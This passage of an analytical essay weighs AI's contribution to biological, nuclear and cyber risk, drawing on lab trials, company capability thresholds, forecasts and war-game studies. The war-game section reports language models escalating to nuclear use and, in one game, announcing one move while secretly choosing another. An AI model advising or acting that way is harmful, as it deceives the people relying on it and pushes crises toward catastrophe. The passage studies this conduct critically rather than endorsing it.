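*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether the advantage carries over to practical work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial, in which 153 beginners worked in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. Hong and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, for the claims that AI-assisted biological attack is one of the most important emerging risks to study and that few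 people have studied whether high test scores lead to better laboratory work.

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the models' safety filters. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

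On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

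The AI group did slightly better on more detailed measures. In the easiest core task, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

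Participants' own opinions are consistent with a modest effect. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lowered their estimate of how much it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

The trial does not measure anyone's chance of making a weapon. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But a real attacker might do better in other ways, because the participants could not study outside the sessions, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks.

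The models also dated from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, argues that bad advice from the models was a large part of the problem. In one core task, participants had to choose the right materials before they began the practical work. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

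Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about double the 21% calculated from the original count of 56.

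If better advice had led all 60 to the right approach, and they had succeeded at the same rate as the people who did take it, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who avoided the models' mistakes may also have been better at practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence about today's models, and only a repeat of the trial would show how much has changed.

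### What the companies have decided

AI companies must judge each new model before releasing it, usually without a laboratory trial of this size. OpenAI's safety framework calls a model's biological capability "High" if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Companies can put safeguards around models they run themselves, but anyone can modify a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are free to download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained such a model to be as capable as possible on dangerous biology. It performed about as well as the best open models from other companies on most of the tests, so releasing it would have added little to what attackers could already download.

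Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

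Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the first threshold but not the second. Treating the first as crossed is a precaution, because Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic doesn't claim that this proves AI can help amateurs build weapons, though people sometimes cite such decisions as proof.

To assess the second threshold, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. Biologists gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Its answers contained few new ideas, gave confident guesses about quantities, and understated practical obstacles until a user challenged them. Users who knew enough to challenge the answers caught more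 of the errors, so experts may gain more from these models than beginners do.

Whether Anthropic's newer models reach the CB-2 threshold is becoming a closer call. In June 2026, Anthropic called its judgement that Mythos 5 fell short "much less clear" than for previous models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 also falls short, but criticises Anthropic for not saying what result would cross the threshold. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. An outside review by MCNAIR notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on exercises with human participants, which are expensive and hard to repeat exactly.

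These determinations describe what a model could do without its safeguards, but the risk to the public also depends on who can get it to do those things. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial research can apply for access to Mythos.

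There is also some evidence about real users. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong 2026) says some of the users were state-backed research groups, but despite its headline, it describes the work only as potentially dangerous research. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Anthropic can report only the cases it detects. But all five involved trained scientists, whereas the trials have mostly studied beginners.

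### What forecasters expect

Researchers have asked people to estimate the chance of a pandemic because no trial can measure it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

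| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about every 330 years on average, and at 1.5% about every 67 years. The safeguards in the last row are measures that stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous answers, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

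Most of the forecasters surveyed expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the risk had already risen to 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that forecasters don't believe this.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the institute asked 77 people about the Active Site trial before its results were known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. Their median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had already passed the virology test. The comparison is loose, because this group included more generalists than the earlier one and also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage. Still, people probably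 give a milestone more weight when it is hypothetical than after it has passed without a disaster.

The forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, they would put the risk at 0.7%.

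So forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Their exact figures don't deserve much weight, particularly because they disagreed so much. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The surveys are more useful for showing the reasoning of people who know the subject, who expect a fivefold rise in beginners' skill to raise the overall risk much less than fivefold.

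### Laboratory skill and accidents

Biologists who doubt that AI adds much usually point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The Federation's participants gave it as one reason nobody can say confidently how much AI helps, and the paper concludes that many of the most serious routes to harm remain speculative.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to recognise common failures and years to learn to diagnose new ones. They think the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills.

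In the Active Site trial, more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow human cells, which many people had assumed would require a teacher, so Jia and colleagues are probably right about individual techniques. But about 94% of participants failed to complete three core tasks in eight weeks, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory. Practical work was still a serious barrier for people without training in 2025. It would hinder a trained biologist much less, and the trial did not measure how much AI would help one.

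Another doubt is about where pandemics are likely to come from. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios that he worries most about an accidental release from a weapons programme, in which a government develops a pathogen it never intends to use and then a worker is infected or a container leaks. Axios cites a US intelligence assessment that China, North Korea and Russia can probably still produce and use traditional biological weapons.

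Such programmes long predate AI and would continue without it. AI could still make Jha's scenario more likely by speeding up the work or drawing in less experienced people. Jha asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed in the next five years, with so many people now working on these things. The number of groups can matter more than how good each one is. If 20 groups each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 33%. Jha now runs a company that aims to detect biological threats, which would give him a commercial reason to stress the danger, but not to attribute it to accidents rather than AI.

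Ordinary research carries a similar risk. A former senior health official from the Trump administration told Axios that the number of laboratories doing this kind of work has gone up "regardless of the science and AI and all that". The Federation also says that dangerous incidents have become more frequent as the number of high-containment laboratories has grown over the past decade. It leaves open whether COVID-19 began with such an incident.

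The forecasts above include all of this, because Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused. Some of the 0.3% baseline therefore has little to do with AI, but the forecasters did not say how much.

### The share that is due to AI

One could count every biological catastrophe in which somebody used AI at some point. As AI becomes normal in laboratories, that share will approach 100% even if AI changes nothing. A more useful figure comes from Ord's subtraction, expressed as a share of the risk:

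share due to AI = (risk with AI − risk without AI) ÷ risk with AI

By this calculation, AI would account for 80% of the risk in the 2025 survey if the risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, but only 25% if safeguards hold it to 0.4%. Both figures use 0.3% as the risk without AI, although the experts presumably expected some AI in 2028. In the later survey, the estimate stayed at 0.3% after AI had passed the virology test, which suggests that 80% is too high for now.

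The next table instead divides human-caused biological risk by source, separating accidents and state programmes from attacks by everyone else. The inputs are assumptions, but the evidence above gives some idea of which values are reasonable.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and state programmes, as a share of the risk without AI | 80% | 50% |
| AI multiplies that part by | 1.05 | 1.5 |
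| Attacks by others, as a share of the risk without AI | 20% | 50% |
| AI multiplies that part by | 1.4 | 5 |
| Total risk compared with a world without AI | 1.12 times | 3.25 times |
| Share due to AI | 11% | 69% |

The low case uses the pooled estimate of 1.4 from the Active Site trial and assumes that the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to laboratory success. The high case uses the experts' fivefold rise, but applies it only to attacks by others. It also assumes that AI makes accidents and state programmes considerably more dangerous, for which there is little direct evidence. Neither case accounts for AI's help with vaccines and outbreak detection.

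On these assumptions, AI accounts for between a tenth and two-thirds of human-caused biological risk. The lower half of the range seems more likely for now, because the only large laboratory trial found a small effect and the strongest public models have safeguards. If a repeat of that trial found a fivefold uplift, that would justify an estimate of half or more. Premise 1 looks right for biology in the sense that even a tenth of this risk is worth worrying about, but a large part of the risk probably does not depend on AI.

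The range leaves out natural epidemics. At least six epidemics have killed more than 100,000 people since 1918: four influenza pandemics, HIV and COVID-19. If all six were natural, that is a rate of about 5% a year, far above any forecast for human-caused outbreaks. If human-caused risk without AI were 0.2% a year, AI would account for less than 1% of the total risk of epidemics this deadly in the low case, and about 8% in the high case.

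Natural pandemics make up almost none of the existential risk from pandemics, since Ord's estimate for them is far below his estimate for engineered ones. But beginners copying known pathogens would also matter much less for existential risk. Most of the danger would come from skilled teams, perhaps with design tools, and no controlled trial has measured how much AI adds to their laboratory work. The range of a tenth to two-thirds is therefore much less reliable for existential risk, and the true share could lie outside it.

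## Nuclear risk: how much AI adds

Nobody can randomly assign countries to nuclear crises with and without AI, so the Active Site trial has no nuclear equivalent. The evidence consists of arguments about how AI could lead to a war, technical studies of particular steps in those arguments, and experiments in which language models play national leaders. AI could plausibly make nuclear war more likely in several ways, but each depends on at least one doubtful step, and AI might also prevent some mistakes.

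### Deterrence and second-strike forces

Nuclear-armed countries avoid attacking each other largely because they expect retaliation. That expectation depends on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to hit back. To protect these weapons, countries hide missiles in submarines, move them on mobile launchers or bury them in hardened silos. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) describes strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. A country has such an incentive if it thinks it can destroy almost all of its rival's weapons, or fears losing its own unless it fires first. Leaders might also start a war by mistake if they believe a false report of an attack.

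### False alarms

Nuclear command, control and communications is the system of sensors, computers, people and radio links that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. But militaries are now adding modern machine learning. The United States is overhauling nearly all its nuclear forces, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will enter first through early-warning sensors and tools that help people make decisions. The dangers it lists include made-up outputs, software flaws that an enemy could exploit, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine over other evidence.

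For AI to cause an accidental war in this way, a system would have to mistake something harmless for an attack, operators would have to miss the error, and a leader would have to order retaliation before anyone corrected it. In past false alarms, people caught the error. In 1979, a training scenario caused American computers to display a massive Soviet attack, but other sensors showed no missiles. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false.

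Better software should produce fewer false alarms, but people may trust it more. The table uses invented figures to show how likely an alarm is to be real. It assumes the system never misses an attack, and that the chance of an attack is one in a million on an ordinary day and one in 1,000 on a crisis day.

| How often the system gives a false alarm | Chance an alarm is real, ordinary day | Chance an alarm is real, crisis |
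|---|---|---|
| One day in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |
| One day in 100,000 | 9% | 99% |

Suppose leaders' willingness to retaliate rises in proportion to how likely they think the alarm is to be real. In a crisis, the better system then cuts the risk of accidental war by almost nine-tenths, because leaders already believed most alarms and now receive far fewer false ones. If leaders mistakenly think the system has improved, false alarms stay as common as before, but on an ordinary day leaders are about nine times as likely to act on one.

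Engineers can count false alarms in peacetime, but they have few crises and no real missile attacks to test a system on. They might therefore not notice if it performs worse in a crisis, when mistakes matter most.

### Less time to decide

Amadae estimates that leaders might have about 15 minutes to respond to an attack, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may shorten response times. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, some US Air Force and Space Force officers favor AI as a way to make decisions faster and get orders through securely.

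However, the defender's use of AI does not change a missile's flight time. If AI could analyse sensor data in seconds instead of minutes, leaders would have more time to think, unless their commanders used the extra speed to demand quicker answers. A country whose submarines could retaliate the next day does not need to decide within 15 minutes. Much of the pressure to decide quickly comes from plans to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, and governments could change those plans without any change to AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. That seems right here, since faster analysis could give leaders more time or less.

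### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

If AI could find a country's hidden missiles, a rival might think it could disarm that country in a single attack. *AI and ISR*, a post on the EA Forum, makes this case, arguing that AI can pick out patterns in satellite images, underwater sound and intercepted signals, and so might expose submarines and mobile launchers that depend on staying hidden. David Stupples, in an article published by City St George's, University of London, predicts that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s.

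A disarming strike would be extremely difficult. As AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains, the attacker would have to track submarines in real time and destroy them all within minutes. A single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. The attacker would also have to track mobile launchers long enough to hit them, and hit every silo almost directly.

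Better submarine detection achieves little until it is nearly perfect. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is about 0.1%. Raising the 50% to 70% would be a major technical advance, but it would increase the chance of destroying all ten to only 2.8%.

Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, claim a planned sensor network could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Even then, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten submarines survived. That figure assumes the submarines' fates are independent, but a breakthrough that exposed one might expose them all.

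People who study submarines mostly doubt that such a breakthrough is near. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US government commission, Horowitz (2026) describes China's plan for a network running from seabed sensors to satellites, with AI to combine the data. He considers China's undersea programme a growing challenge to the US Navy, especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. But the network is still in development, and he thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is difficult, which limits the data AI can receive.

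Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Sanchez considered quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that the only real improvement comes from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for the noise a submarine makes. Those gains are incremental. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that global warming is shortening the range at which sonar can detect submarines in most of the areas it studied.

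Some countries' nuclear forces are more vulnerable than others'. Russian and Chinese missile submarines stay relatively close to home because they are easier for American submarines to detect (Stefanick, 2025). According to a Stanton Foundation memo (2022), North Korea's reliance on mobile launchers is a weakness in its ability to retaliate, but the conditions for a fully disarming strike have not yet been met. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of studies on submarines, mobile missiles, command systems and missile defence. Overall, the studies suggest that American prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war are "poor and declining".

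Even if the technology fails, a government that expects to lose its hidden weapons may build more of them or plan to fire them sooner. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists hype among the reasons countries test and field new weapons, so exaggerated claims about how easily submarines can be found could be dangerous.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that AI experts understand the new technology but not nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts are not necessarily up to date on AI. Unfamiliarity with deterrence may explain why people outside the field often expect submarines to become easy to detect soon. But there is also reason for some caution about Sanchez's "decades", since nuclear experts may overlook the possibility that AI might speed up sensor research. Even so, their argument rests largely on how sound and radio waves travel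 through seawater, which better software cannot change.

### Cyberattacks on command networks

AI might also help an attacker break into the networks that control nuclear weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) opens with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. This is good evidence that AI can help with the first step of a cyberattack, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone could get into a nuclear command network, which governments generally keep separate from the public internet.

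To prevent retaliation, an attacker that got in would still have to block every route by which a leader could send an order, and be confident of having done so. A mistake would leave it facing a nuclear-armed enemy that knew it was under attack. An intrusion seems more likely to start a nuclear war through a misunderstanding. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports experts' concern that militaries find it increasingly hard to separate decisions about nuclear weapons from decisions about conventional ones. During a conventional war, a country that hacked its enemy's communications to follow troop movements might enter a system that also carries nuclear orders. The victim could not easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing a first strike.

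AI makes the intrusion more likely, but the misunderstanding depends on how the networks are built and whether the two governments are talking. Separate networks and a working hotline would help whether or not the hackers used AI.

### A race for advanced AI

In another scenario, one country is about to build AI so powerful that its rival expects its own nuclear weapons to stop deterring attacks. The rival attacks before that happens, perhaps by bombing data centres. It would be acting on a belief like the one in the title of the AI Frontiers article, that a gap in AI capabilities can endanger nuclear deterrence.

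The least plausible step is a rival's decision to use nuclear weapons against the country leading in AI. That country could still retaliate with its own, so the rival would be choosing near-certain devastation now over a possible defeat later. Sabotage or a conventional attack is more plausible, and either could escalate to nuclear war, as other conflicts between nuclear powers could.

The doubts about submarine tracking suggest that a lead in AI may not let a country find its rival's missiles, which would give the rival less reason to panic. But a government with poor information about a secret AI project could easily overestimate it and act on that belief. This route depends on future systems and how leaders react to them, so even a rough probability would be mostly guesswork.

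### Language models as national leaders

The most publicized experiments put language models in charge of imaginary countries. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. In each simulation, one model controlled eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

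All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over a simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1–0.2% of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's actions, and about 7% of those by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, and the researchers presented the work as a proof of concept.

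Small changes to the set-up can greatly affect how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a simpler version of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about de-escalation reduced its average escalation score by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons altogether. They tested only one model, with ten runs for each condition.

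Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used much more capable models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one, which could differ. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table shows how many of those sides reached each level.

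| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for use against military forces on the battlefield, while strategic attacks hit an enemy's homeland. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives a higher figure for tactical use, 95% of games, because it counts any game in which either side used tactical weapons.

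The figures for all-out war come from only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war in one of them. The other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step short of all-out war, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons on 17% of the sides it played without a deadline and on all of those with one. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

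Payne's games may have encouraged this behaviour. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the rules made aggressive players more likely to win and sometimes forced them to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, report a result consistent with this from a game in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and say they cannot tell whether escalation comes from the models or from the game.

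*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test that asked single questions instead of running whole games. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, where the models advised real nuclear-armed countries, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, while nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

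The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same question about a crisis five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases it recommended a nuclear threat or attack only some of the times it was asked. This inconsistency would be a serious fault in an adviser, even one that was moderate on average.

### Why a game does not measure what countries do

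The gap between Payne's 95% of games and Jensen and colleagues' 2% of answers illustrates how much the results depend on the test. Neither figure is the chance that a country will use nuclear weapons, because the researchers chose the crises and the results don't show how often such crises happen. The models also didn't face a real leader's risk of losing their country by starting a nuclear war.

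In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026), who specialise in nuclear strategy and war games, make the more basic objection that war games are a way to study human judgement. Researchers can therefore learn about the models from a game with only AI players, but not about how people would fight a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because they were trained on books and official statements that dwell on threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter their enemies, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

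The experiments would matter more if leaders took advice from models, but the advice would affect a decision only if it differed from what human staff would have said and the leader followed it. Suppose staff consult a model in a third of crises, its advice is more aggressive than theirs in half of those, and it changes the leader's mind in a tenth of that half. The model would then push a leader towards escalation in one crisis out of 60.

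There is some evidence on the middle step. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on their scenarios, so their results don't show whether newer models are also more aggressive than experts. How often leaders would follow such advice may matter most, but it is harder to study.

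### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees the agreement as a sign of growing international consensus. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have now made some form of this commitment: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

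*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) relates the summit agreement to the popular fear that leaders might let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. But a country could keep the agreement and still use AI to detect an attack, judge how serious it was and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to say yes or no. The officers in the TWZ article say humans will always be "in or at least on the loop". A system with a human in the loop needs approval to act, while one with a human on the loop can act unless someone stops it, which is a much weaker safeguard if events move quickly.

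Rules for these earlier stages are less developed. Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Hirsh in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. The Federation had already held a workshop on the subject in February 2025. The resulting *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) calls it one of the most important subjects in national security and one of the most poorly understood outside a few small communities. The Federation later published Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, on the modernisation of nuclear command.

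In *Converging Risks*, the Federation recommends independent review, records that investigators can check afterwards, and tests of how people behave when using AI systems connected with nuclear weapons. Such tests could measure automation bias directly, by giving officers faulty AI advice in an exercise and counting how often they catch it. The results would be more useful evidence about accidental war than another game between two language models.

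### Causes that do not depend on AI

Most of what makes nuclear war possible has little to do with AI. The United States, Russia and China have 11,082 nuclear warheads between them, according to a November 2026 headline on the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Issues* page. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Republic of Agora (2025) linked the decline of arms control to concern about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

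Nuclear risk also depends on doctrine. Jensen and colleagues note that some countries, such as Pakistan, threaten to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack. A border war with India could therefore turn nuclear without any failure of technology. They also cite the UN's disarmament chief, who told the Security Council in 2023 that the risk of nuclear use was higher than at any time since the Cold War. Language models had barely entered military use by then, so they can hardly have been the main reason the risk was so high.

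Some writers overstate AI's role in recent alarm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed AI as only one of several dangers when it moved the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes the move to fear of AI in nuclear decision-making. In a post for the Federation of American Scientists, a staff member who began their career in nuclear non-proliferation writes that AI has "supercharged the threat of nuclear weapons", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports so far.

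A rough calculation illustrates how uncertain AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war is. Suppose that, without AI, false alarms and other accidents make up a quarter of the risk, and deliberate escalation makes up the rest. If AI doubled the risk from accidents and raised the risk from deliberate escalation by a tenth, the total would rise by about a third, and AI would account for about a quarter of the new total. But if AI halved the risk from accidents and changed nothing else, the total would fall by an eighth.

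The evidence cannot rule out either case. An increase seems somewhat more likely, because militaries are adopting these systems before anyone has properly tested how officers use them. Even in the bad case, three-quarters of the risk would exist without AI. Arms control, safer doctrine and better communication between rivals could reduce that part, and probably some of AI's share.

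## Other hazards: cyberattack, climate change, volcanoes and asteroids

Premise 2 is that AI changes the risk of most important hazards, so showing that it does so for pandemics and nuclear war is not enough. Among the other hazards, AI has its clearest effect on cyberattacks, which are becoming more common. Its effect on climate change is small and could be good or bad, and it has no effect on how often volcanoes erupt or asteroids head for the Earth.

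### More cyberattacks

In July 2025, about 50 experts met in Washington and broadly agreed that AI had made only an incremental difference to cyberattackers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), criminals had little reason to build new tools because they were still making plenty of money from stolen passwords, known software flaws and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access).

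On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had adopted programs designed to help organisations test their own defences. These programs direct AI agents to search for weaknesses, try to exploit them and adjust after each failure. They run on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

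The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, describes AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also says it has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

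None of these statements includes a count, so it is hard to tell how big the rise is. Part of it may be that these attacks are now recognized more often. Artex, the most prominent attack program, is easy to identify because it sometimes leaves its own name in the traffic and files it creates. Some of the attackers would have attacked even without AI, so their attacks should not be counted as amplification.

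The NCSC adds that attackers have not exploited any new kind of weakness. AI lets them work faster, search more thoroughly and spend less, so they find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years. The centre thinks standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

### What would make a cyberattack catastrophic

To cause a global catastrophe, cyberattackers would have to get into the computers that run machinery, make the machinery fail in many places at once, and keep it out of action for longer than people can manage without it. Stealing data from a thousand organisations is a serious crime, but it kills hardly anyone.

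AI already helps attackers prepare to break into industrial computers. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written scripts against a common type of Siemens controller, a small computer that operates equipment such as pumps. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports the agencies' view that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), an expert says that attackers might previously have had to buy a controller or study its manuals.

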